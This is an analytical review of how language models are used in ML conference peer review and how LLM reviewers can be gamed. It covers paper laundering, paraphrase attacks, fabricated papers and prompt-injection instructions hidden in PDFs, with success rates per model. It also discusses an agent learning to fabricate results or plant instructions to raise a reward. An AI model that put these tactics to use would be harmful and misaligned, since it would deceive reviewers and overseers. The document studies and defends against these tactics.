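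ICLR 2024 was the first ICLR whose reviewers had access to ChatGPT. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*The AI Review Lottery*, 2024) ran GPTZero's detector on all 28,028 reviews from that year. After subtracting the rate at which it wrongly flagged human-written reviews from earlier years, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. Nearly half of the papers had at least one review that the detector flagged.

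Two years later, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Baumann and colleagues used these labels. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, but false positives probably explain very little of the 21%. NeurIPS (2026) reports that audits put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean fewer than about 76 reviews at ICLR 2026.

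A bigger uncertainty is how to count reviews that a person wrote and a language model polished. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which five detectors frequently labeled such reviews as AI-written. The 21% may therefore include reviews in which a person made the judgments and a model only edited the wording.

Kim, Deng and colleagues studied ICML 2026, which banned LLMs for some reviewers and allowed others to use them only to understand papers and polish their own writing. They ran Pangram on a sample of reviews and surveyed reviewers anonymously.

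| Reviews or reviewers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 reviews | GPTZero | At least 15.8% AI-assisted |
| ICLR 2026 reviews | Pangram | 21% fully AI-generated, over half with some AI involvement |
| ICML 2026 reviews of papers under the ban | Pangram | 48% AI-generated or mixed |
| ICML 2026 reviews of other papers | Pangram | 63% AI-generated or mixed |
| ICML 2026 reviewers under the ban | Survey | 22.5% used an LLM |
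| ICML 2026 reviewers with limited permission | Survey | 91.5% used an LLM |

The ban clearly didn't keep language models out, but the detector and the survey give different estimates of how often reviewers broke it. Some reviewers may not have admitted breaking the rules, even anonymously, and the survey left out those ICML had already caught. The detector may have mistaken some human writing for AI writing.

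Some reviewers with limited permission to use language models also broke the rules. Of the reviewers in this group, 36.5% reported at least one explicitly prohibited use, such as having a model suggest criticisms (24.2%) or identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had a model check technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention.

Area chairs use language models too. Of the 160 ICML area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used one, and nearly half of those who described their use had a model synthesize the reviews. A developer who uses acceptance instead of average review scores as a reward therefore can't assume that people made the decisions unaided.

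Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or questionable use of language models often blamed their workload, which is still growing. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) report in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers with public ratings by early November 2026. Assuming three hours per review, they estimate that the first round took 188 working years.

### Feedback for 18,946 reviews

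ICLR 2025 tried using a language model to improve human reviews instead of replacing them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers randomly divided the submissions into three equal groups and selected none, half or all of each submission's reviews for feedback, depending on the group.

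The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It made five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5.

1. Two calls separately read the paper and the review, and suggest improvements to particular comments.
2. A third call merges the two lists.
3. A fourth checks the suggestions for accuracy and removes trivial ones.
4. A fifth pairs each suggestion with the reviewer's comment.
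5. Four automated tests check that the feedback is constructive, addresses the reviewer, adds something to what the reviewer wrote, and has the right format. If it fails, the system starts again, and after a second failure it sends nothing.

The reviewer received the feedback about an hour after submitting the review and could ignore it. Authors and area chairs never saw it, and the model's input did not include the reviewer's scores.

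Of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, 18,946 received it, and most of the others didn't need any. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words, but their reviewers had chosen to revise. It is fairer to compare all the reviews selected for feedback with all those that weren't, and that difference was only 14 words.

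Thakkar and colleagues had two AI researchers compare the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so it doesn't represent all the revisions. Length may also have helped the revised versions, since Goldberg and colleagues found that padding alone raises a review's rating.

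The feedback made reviews longer and probably clearer, but the experiment didn't test whether it made reviewers' judgments more accurate. Thakkar and colleagues would have needed papers with known flaws, or later evidence of which papers were right, to test that. The system was also poorly suited to correcting mistakes. It rarely commented on misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the error and quote the passage that proved it.

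The model sometimes supplied the substance of a criticism, although its designers had told it not to add new ideas. One reviewer complained that a paper considered few visual tasks beyond classification. The model suggested asking how the method could be adapted to object detection or segmentation, and what challenges would arise. The reviewer pasted both questions into the review almost word for word, so authors would have read them as a human expert's questions.

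Average scores changed by about the same amount in both groups. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the papers with none, a difference that is not statistically significant. With a third of the papers in the control group, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The feedback may have had no effect on acceptance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a modest one.

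Some reviewers had reservations about the tool. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*. Kim, Deng and colleagues summarize the result as a tension between efficiency and worries about fairness and accountability.

### Do AI-assisted reviews give higher scores?

Russo Latona and colleagues reported that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 scored papers 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale than human reviews of the same papers. When an AI-assisted review and a human review differed in score, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

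They also estimated the effect on acceptance. For each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review, they looked for a similar paper with only human reviews and the same scores from all but one reviewer. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who are short of time or unsure of the subject may be more likely to use a model and less willing to give a harsh score. Emi found that scores at ICLR 2026 also rose with the amount of AI involvement and concludes that reviewers are handing over their judgment, but the same difference between reviewers could explain that result.

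The difference of only 0.14 points suggests that most reviewers in 2024 still chose their own scores. When Baumann and colleagues had two newer models review ICLR papers, the models scored them about two to three points higher than people did. If reviewers had copied scores that lenient, the difference would have been much larger.

ICML's experiment assigned the rules at random, which avoids the problem of who chooses to use a model. For 29.4% of the main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban. ICML randomly switched 1,686 of the remaining 16,877 papers to it. It also took 1,920 reviewers who would accept either rule and randomly assigned each to the ban or to limited permission. Kim, Deng and colleagues could then compare reviews from both groups on the same 940 papers.

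| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers without the ban | Reviewers of the same paper: permission minus ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not compared |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

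Reviews were about 5.5% to 7% longer when reviewers could use an LLM, and almost nothing else changed. Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher for papers where LLMs were allowed, but adjusting for review length halved that difference, and it didn't appear in the comparison between reviewers of the same paper.

ICML's ban had little effect on scores, but that doesn't show that AI assistance has little effect. Many reviewers ignored the ban, so AI use didn't differ much between the two groups. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews from the randomly banned reviewers as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the others, so the ban changed only about 13 reviews in 100.

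If AI assistance raised a score by 0.14 points, the average difference between the two groups would be 0.14 × 0.128 = 0.018 points. The 95% interval for the observed difference was −0.067 to 0.071, which is too wide to distinguish a difference that small from zero. This comparison would usually detect an effect only if AI assistance changed a score by about half a point or more. Comparing whole papers is more sensitive, because there are more of them and the ban made a bigger difference to who used AI, but it would still miss an effect much smaller than 0.17 points.

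The ICLR 2024 result could still be right. Kim, Deng and colleagues point out that the ban did change how many reviewers used LLMs, so noncompliance can't fully explain the near-zero effects. But noncompliance does weaken the experiment a good deal. The ban may also have mostly stopped reviewers from using LLMs to polish their writing, and there is little reason to think that polishing would change a score.

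### Catching reviewers who broke the ban

ICML enforced the ban by hiding instructions in papers where a language model would read them but a human wouldn't see them. For each paper, the organizers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in any review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). A reviewer who gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases.

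The check found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use LLMs. A person looked at every case. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person reviewing on their authors' behalf had broken the agreement. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

The method produces few false positives but misses most violations. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, far below both the survey's figure and Pangram's. Reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the model's answer or removing the hidden text, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but some reviewers in the survey said the method was already obsolete because newer models can ignore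 the instruction.

ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it. ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. It considered the detectors' accuracy "far from perfect" and left area chairs to decide whether a flagged review was bad.

### An official AI review for every paper

AAAI took the most direct approach. For its 2026 conference, it provided an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers in full review. These reviews were clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. They didn't replace any human reviewers.

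Biswas and colleagues' system reviewed each paper in five stages, which examined its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. On 783 copies of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one planted flaw, the complete system found 63.9% of the flaws, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. The significance stage found 53% of the significance flaws, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

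Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising new points. They rated AI reviews worse for exaggerating minor issues and making technical errors. Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Authors, who had no part in the decision, were more enthusiastic than committee members.

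Only 13.8% of the committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. But if two reviewers each independently had a 13.8% chance of changing their minds, at least one would do so for about a quarter of papers. People may also underestimate how much what they read has influenced them.

Nobody can check this against the scores, because AAAI gave every paper an AI review. Withholding the AI review from a random tenth of papers would have shown whether the AI reviews changed decisions and whether they made human reviewers agree more.

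### Human scores are no longer independent

A developer might collect human scores to check an LLM reviewer, or to use as a reward that doesn't share its biases. Both uses require the human reviewers to judge papers independently. If some of them consult a language model, its errors will appear in both sets of scores, and agreement between the two sets will look like stronger evidence than it is.

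Collecting more human reviews won't remove these errors. Suppose a model overrates a certain kind of paper by 2 points and 21% of reviewers copy its score. The average human score for such papers will be 0.42 points too high, however many reviewers the developer adds. If half the reviewers copy it, the average will be 1 point too high. This is a pessimistic example, since reviewers use different models and many reviewers still choose their own scores.

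Reviewers' scores have shown little sign of converging so far. Two reviewers who copied the same model should agree more than two who worked alone. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two first-round judgments of the same ICLR paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.20 in 2026 and 0.19 in 2027. Yet Gusev found that the overlap between reviewers' written criticisms nearly doubled from 2026 to 2027. Language models may have changed reviewers' written comments more than their scores.

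Reviewers' ratings may also have converged somewhat despite the falling correlation. Arbuzov and colleagues found that ratings of different papers became more alike between 2023 and 2025, which lowers the correlation even if reviewers behave as before. Ratings of the same paper also moved slightly closer together over those years, but the data don't show whether language models were the reason.

Much of the evidence about human reviewers, including both NeurIPS consistency experiments and the *BMJ*'s tests with planted errors, predates ChatGPT and so describes people working without language models. A developer who hires reviewers today may get something different, and ICML's experience suggests that asking them not to use LLMs won't be enough to prevent this. Reviews up to ICLR 2023 were written before ChatGPT came out, so they are independent of it, but they cover only older research.

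## What raises a language model's score without improving the research?

An LLM reviewer's mistakes harm training most when an author can cause them on purpose, because an agent can learn to do the same. Researchers have measured how much different changes to a paper affect its score, from ordinary rewriting to hiding instructions in the file.

### One automatic rewrite

Paper laundering means rewriting a paper with a language model to raise its review score without changing its scientific content. Baumann and colleagues tried it on the same 60 ICLR 2026 papers they used to compare AI and human reviews.

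1. An LLM reviewer reads the original paper and gives it a review and a score from 1 to 10.
2. A rewriting model receives the paper's source file and the review, and rewrites the main text once, with the aim of getting a higher score. It must keep all the figures and tables, leave the appendix unchanged, and stay within 5% of the original length. It can't run any experiments.
3. An LLM reviewer scores the new version.

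They repeated this with four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across the 24 combinations, the score rose by 0.45 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every one. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents.

A gain of 0.45 points is 5% of the scale's range. Opus deducted slightly more, 6 points out of 100, from papers with no experiments section or tables, although the papers and models were different.

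The rewrites changed some of the scientific content. Baumann and colleagues found that the rewrites added an average of 52 hedging words per paper, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. They also added an average of 34 emphasis words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. When Baumann and colleagues compared the two versions of five papers by hand, most of the changes were to style, but one rewrite contained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem with no proof. The instructions encouraged such additions by requiring the model to fix every weakness and add missing content without giving it any way to do the missing work.

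So the 0.45 points come from a combination of better prose, verbal answers to the reviewer's complaints, and some fabrication. The five papers were drawn from those that had gained at least a point, so fabrication may be less common across all the papers than in these five.

One objection is that clearer writing deserves a higher score. Conferences ask reviewers to rate clarity, and the extra hedging may even be an improvement if the original paper overstated its results. Baumann and colleagues agree that language models can make papers easier to read. They reply that no human checks these rewrites, that the changes serve the AI reviewer's preferences, and that papers become more alike. (The average similarity between the papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529.)

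Their experiment can't show how much of the increase was deserved. No human experts compared the two versions blind. All four sets of instructions also asked for a higher score, so there was no plain copyedit to compare with.

After rewrites by two GPT models, GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign that models prefer their own writing, but without rewrites by Claude, the result could also mean that GPT reviewers are easier to influence.

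### Paraphrasing only the abstract

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) held the content more nearly constant by changing only the abstract. Kaneko collected 128 unaccepted papers from each of five conferences, all of which LLM reviewers had given less than half the maximum score. An automated search tried many paraphrases of each abstract and kept the highest-scoring one. For comparison, a model produced the same number of paraphrases without seeing any scores.

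| Conference and scale | Original | Plain paraphrase | Paraphrase guided by scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 (0 to 10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 to 6.4 |
| AAAI 2025 (1 to 8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 to 5.7 |
| NeurIPS 2025 (1 to 6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 to 4.8 |
| ICML 2025 (1 to 5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

The ranges in the last column cover five paraphrasing models. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all fairly old by now.

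The guided paraphrases scored much higher than the plain ones with the LLM reviewers, but better writing probably explains little of the difference. Three PhD students rated 64 of the abstracts on a scale from 0 to 2. The guided paraphrases averaged 1.7 to 1.8 for keeping the original meaning and 1.6 to 1.8 for sounding natural, about the same as the plain ones. However, a claim could have become slightly bolder without changing its rating on a three-level scale.

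Chance may explain some of the increase. Kaneko chose papers that LLM reviewers had scored low, so their scores would probably rise a little if the models scored them again unchanged. That could account for much of the gain from plain paraphrasing. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores also tends to pick one that is high partly by chance.

The gains carry over to other reviewers, which is the best evidence against luck as the main explanation. Averaged over the conferences, the original papers scored 2.7. The guided paraphrases scored 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with reviewers not used in it, so about a third to three fifths of the gain carried over, depending on the model. Keeping the reviewer's identity secret would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

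The written reviews hardly became more positive as the scores rose, so a person who read only the comments might not notice the change. Paraphrasing the abstract once more before review removed part of the gain in score.

The search needed about 2,000 reviews per paper. That is a lot for one author but much less of an obstacle in training, where an agent gets a score for every paper anyway.

### Bold claims and disclosed limitations

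Authors can also describe the same results more favorably, by making bolder claims, stressing the work's importance, or answering criticism with more confidence than the evidence supports. Direct tests of these tactics on LLM reviewers are hard to find. In the rewrites that Baumann and colleagues checked by hand, abstracts became more confident and introductions listed more contributions, but so much else changed that the effect of confidence alone is unknown. Evidence on rebuttals is especially scarce, perhaps because most experiments have the model score a paper once without showing it a reply. Language models often agree too readily with their users, so a confident reply might well raise a score, though this is a guess.

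Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, *Are We There Yet?*, which found that language models were 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that the authors had already disclosed. An author could exploit this by disclosing a few harmless limitations, which might then fill the review's list of weaknesses in place of more serious ones.

It could also discourage honesty. If the reviewer lowers the score for each limitation it repeats, an agent will score higher by leaving limitations out. Which of these happens depends on how repeated limitations affect the score, which the figure of 4.5 doesn't measure because it covers only the text of the reviews. Baumann and colleagues told their LLM reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, but an agent could satisfy that instruction with a standard paragraph of minor caveats.

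### Famous affiliations

Human reviewers favor well-known authors when they can see the names, and some language models seem to do the same. According to Kaneko, both *Prestige over merit* (2025) and *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that LLM reviewers rejected identical papers more often when the authors came from lower-ranked institutions. *Justice in Judgment* also gives examples of reviews that mention the affiliation. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often listed a weaker institution as a concern but never mentioned a stronger one. QwQ-32B sometimes praised the stronger institution and rated its paper higher, and in a few cases did the reverse. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites studies that also found a preference for senior authors and prolific ones.

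*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) found that the affiliation shown on a paper had no significant effect on how models judged it. Five open models guessed which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 published papers came from. Each model judged every paper three times, once with no affiliation, once with the US National Institutes of Health, and once with the Walter Reed Army Institute. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 came closest to a significant effect, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.054.

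This is fairly weak evidence that the models are fair. The best model chose the right quarter only 35% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and the models put most papers in the middle two quarters whatever the affiliation. Ratings that depend so little on the paper may not depend much on the affiliation either. The "less prestigious" institute is also well known in medicine. The test treated the three judgments of each paper as unrelated, although comparing them directly would have made a small bias easier to detect.

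The same article cites an earlier test by von Wedel and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 judged 30 abstracts combined with 30 affiliations. Acceptance rates for more and less prestigious institutions differed by 1.7%, compared with 12.5% in earlier research on human reviewers. The bias therefore seems to vary widely with the model and task.

Prestige bias is the easiest problem in this section to fix. A developer can delete names and affiliations before the model reads the paper, which also stops an agent from raising its score by inventing famous ones.

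### Convincing papers with no research behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM reviewers would accept unsound papers. GPT-5 wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run, and three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored them. Jiang and colleagues had the same models score 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions and set the acceptance threshold to match ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%.

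| Threshold for the average score | Fabricated papers accepted |
|---|---|
| 7, which matches ICLR's acceptance rate | 32% to 67% |
| 6.67, above which real papers had at least an even chance of acceptance | 49% to 82% |

The ranges cover six ways of presenting the fabricated results. Even the least successful did about as well as real submissions.

The thresholds differ by only a third of a point, equivalent to one more point from one of the three reviewers. Using the looser threshold instead of the stricter one raised acceptance by 15 to 18 percentage points. Many of the fabricated papers therefore scored close to the thresholds, where a small gain from better wording could change whether a paper was accepted.

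Jiang and colleagues didn't have GPT-5 write up real experiments for comparison, so some of the success may come from how GPT-5 writes, which would help a sound paper as much as an unsound one. The reviewers also saw only the manuscript, and a careful human given only that might be fooled too. But an agent rewarded by these reviewers would have little reason to spend hours on an experiment when it could make up the results.

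### Instructions hidden in the paper

Some authors hide instructions to the language model in their papers, which is called prompt injection. In June 2025, several preprints turned out to contain such instructions. They resembled the ones ICML later used to catch reviewers, but asked for a favorable review. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) reports that top conferences had accepted some of these papers. ICLR's 2026 policy treats such instructions as research misconduct.

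The instructions in those preprints may not have worked very well. Collu and colleagues put one of these instructions into two rejected ICLR papers and had GPT-4o review each version five times. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. Both scores were already high without the instruction, which left little room for them to rise.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, avoided this problem by also testing an instruction to review the paper unfavorably. He used 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024 and counted how often each model rated a paper borderline accept or better. Human reviewers did so 43% of the time.

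| Model | No instruction | Favorable instruction | Unfavorable instruction | Ratings not on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium seem barely affected if we look only at the favorable instruction, but an unfavorable instruction of a sentence or two could completely determine their verdict.

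Llama and DeepSeek seem to resist both instructions, but more than half of their ratings were numbers the review form didn't allow, such as 4. They may have ignored both the hidden text and the form because they weren't good at following instructions. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate. If so, the models most useful as reviewers would also have been the easiest to manipulate.

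### Are newer models safer?

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. A general instruction to be positive raised the average score only from 6.86 to 7.21. An instruction aimed at the rating itself produced a perfect 10 in 30% of cases, although GPT-5-mini had never given a 10 without it. The older GPT-4o-mini gave a 10 in nearly 57% of cases with that instruction.

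In May 2026, Li and colleagues reported results for all 12 of their models. They counted how many of the papers a model had originally scored below 8 rose to 8 or more once they contained a hidden instruction. The ranges below cover three conferences.

| Model | Papers originally below 8 | Share of these raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% to 70% | 26% to 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% to 47% | 65% to 71% |
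| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% to 44% | 63% to 69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% to 29% | 25% to 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% to 91% | 7% to 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% to 100% | 0% to 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% to 97% | 0.3% to 5% |

OpenAI's models became more resistant to the instruction. Across all three conferences, it raised 67% of low-scoring papers to 8 or more with GPT-4o-mini but 1.8% with GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, however, resisted it no better than the previous Flash model, so a developer can't assume that a newer model is safer without testing it.

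Gemini 3 Flash gave most papers an 8 or more without any instruction, so the attack changed whether a paper scored at least 8 for only 8% to 29% of all papers. GPT-5.4 rarely gave an 8, so that score was a harder threshold for the attack to reach. Only 7% to 13% of GPT-5.4's low scores rose by any amount, and some of those increases may be due to chance, because Li and colleagues don't report how many scores fell.

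GPT-5.4's figure may also understate the risk, because Li and colleagues tried only one instruction on it. On Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction had a larger effect than anything else they varied. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-5-mini, which mostly resisted a general instruction but often followed a targeted one.

Results for GPT-5-mini differ widely between the three studies. Keuper's instruction raised its acceptances from 54% to 100%, Zhu and colleagues' general instruction added 0.35 points, and Li and colleagues' instruction raised 7% to 8% of low-scoring papers to an 8. Some of the difference comes from the measures, since Keuper counted a 6 as acceptance and Li and colleagues required an 8. The reviewing prompts differed too. Zhu and colleagues gave the model reference papers for each score and told it to be critical, but it still gave 82% of the ICLR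 papers a 6 or more, which left little room for acceptances to increase. Keuper also put the instruction before the paper's text, where the model may have been more likely to treat it as coming from the user. A model's resistance therefore depends on the whole setup, including the prompt and the way the model reads the file.

### What filtering removes

The simplest defense is to keep the model from seeing text that a human can't see. Keuper hid text in a PDF in two ways and checked which programs passed it on. Programs that extract the text stored in the file passed it on every time. These included ChatGPT's website and PyMuPDF, a common library for reading PDFs. Programs that work from an image of the page, as Google's Gemini website seems to, did not pass it on. Mistral's document reader passed it on when given a PDF but not when given images.

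Converting every page to an image before review should therefore stop most instructions of this kind. Li and colleagues hid text differently, by making the page display something harmless, and didn't test any defenses. A program that reads only the image should get the harmless version, so conversion would probably work there too. It may introduce some errors, because equations and tables are hard to read correctly from an image.

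Searching for suspicious phrases is less dependable, since an author can change the wording. A filter for hidden text also misses instructions in plain view. Authors have to hide their instructions because a person might read the paper, but in a training run perhaps nobody does, so an agent could put the instruction in an ordinary paragraph. Neither kind of filter would catch a laundered paper or a well-chosen abstract, because their text is all visible and looks like normal scientific writing.

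### From scores to decisions

All these experiments measured scores from language models, or acceptance rates calculated from those scores. None measured whether a conference changed its decision. The effect on decisions is probably smaller, at least where people still write most of the reviews.

If the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews labeled as fully AI-generated were spread randomly across papers, a paper with four reviews had a 61% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.79⁴). If one of the four reviewers copies a model's score, laundering would raise that score by 0.45 points and the average by only 0.11. A hidden instruction that turned a 4 into an 8 would raise the average by one point, which could easily decide a borderline case. Either effect could be much smaller if the reviewer uses the model's comments but chooses their own score.

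Hidden instructions might also soften the comments, which would matter at a conference like AAAI, where the official AI review has no score. Li and colleagues report that the number of negative remarks fell in 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews of low-scoring papers. This may not reflect an effect of the instructions, because if the model had simply reviewed the same papers twice, the second review might have had fewer negative remarks nearly half the time. Zhu and colleagues found that a general instruction left the topics of GPT-5-mini's praise and criticism almost unchanged.

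A developer who uses an LLM reviewer's score as a reward has no other reviewers or area chair to dilute these effects. The reward would include the full 0.45 points from a rewrite and the full gain from a made-up experiment.

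## How have AI-written papers fared with real reviewers?

AI-written papers have passed peer review several times since 2025, mostly at workshops, smaller events that run alongside a conference and accept more preliminary work. The best-documented case is a paper by the AI Scientist, because its developers published detailed criticisms of the paper and its code.

### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

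Lu and colleagues submitted three of the AI Scientist's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on failed ideas and other limitations of deep learning. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. The workshop accepted 70% of the 43 papers it reviewed.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold. Lu and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. But they did not give it a meta-review, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected it at that stage.

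Nobody edited the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe the selection in their technical report.

1. The AI Scientist proposed about 20 research ideas on the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to favor practical applications and got about 20 more.
2. The team picked the three most promising ideas.
3. The AI Scientist carried out the whole project several times for each idea and wrote a manuscript each time.
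4. The team read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

Yamada and colleagues tested whether the system could write at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would. This was likely to happen at this workshop even with typical submissions. If three submissions each have a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one will get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and on average about two will. Even after this selection, one of The AI Scientist's three papers was accepted, which suggests that its papers were weaker than the typical submission, though three papers are too few to be confident.

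The team's own reviews were similar. The team thought the successful paper was good enough for the workshop, but that none of the three met the main conference's standard. They gave the successful paper 5 out of 10 as a workshop paper and 4 out of 10 as a conference paper.

### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper is about whether adding a penalty during training helps a neural network handle new combinations of familiar symbols. In tests on simple arithmetic, such as 3+4, the penalty didn't help.

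The paper describes its 200 test expressions as "not seen during training", but when Yamada and colleagues ran the code, they found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The overlapping expressions can't test whether the network handles new combinations, because it had already practiced them.

The real overlap was probably much larger. The published code picks two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator, so with the two operators that Yamada and colleagues used in their check, there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. The training set has 1,000 random examples, so the chance that it includes any given test expression is

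1 − (161/162)^1000 = 99.8%

Only about 115 of the 200 test expressions would be distinct. Since 115/200 is 57.5%, Yamada and colleagues seem to have counted each shared expression once and then divided by all 200. Even with four operators, about 95% of the test expressions would also be in the training set. The paper therefore mostly measured how well the network had memorized expressions from its training set, and its conclusion about new combinations has little support.

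The team found other mistakes too. The paper describes a penalty on the network's hidden states (its running memory of the expression), but the code applies it to the embeddings (which represent the individual input symbols). The text describes two versions of the network as about equally accurate, although a figure shows one at 100% and the other far lower. The paper also credits a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997.

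The workshop's reviewers couldn't have discovered the misplaced penalty without the code, and one of them repeated the paper's incorrect description in their summary. But they could have noticed the contradictory figure, and perhaps suspected the overlap because there are few ways to combine two digits. Two of the three reviewers allowed Yamada and colleagues to publish their reviews, and neither review mentions these problems. One of these two reviewers rated their confidence 2 out of 5, which meant they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

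### Do newer models write better papers?

Lu and colleagues also had the AI Scientist write papers using models released between 2023 and 2025. Papers by newer models tended to score higher, and the model's release date explained about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Papers by the newest models scored close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. Lu and colleagues take this as a strong sign that future versions will be much more capable.

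All of these scores came from the team's own Automated Reviewer. Lu and colleagues had tested it on mostly human-written conference submissions, so those tests don't show how well it distinguishes good AI-written papers from bad ones.

The scores could have risen for reasons other than better research. Newer models write more polished prose, and rewording alone can raise an LLM reviewer's score. The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, so it may give higher scores to writing by similar models, such as OpenAI's o3, one of the newest in the comparison. Newer models may also be better at making a failed or invented experiment look convincing.

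The comparison also combines two versions of the AI Scientist. The older version starts from human-written code, while the newer one writes its own code and explores many experiments. If the newer models mostly ran in the newer version, the change of system could explain some of the increase. The samples are also small, with three papers per model in the older version and six in the newer one.

A second result avoids some of these problems. Papers from the newer version of the AI Scientist also scored higher when it had more computing power to run experiments, and each average covers 30 papers. But the same judge scored them, and a paper with more experiments has more results to report, whether or not they are correct. The averages also stayed between roughly 3 and 4 out of 10.

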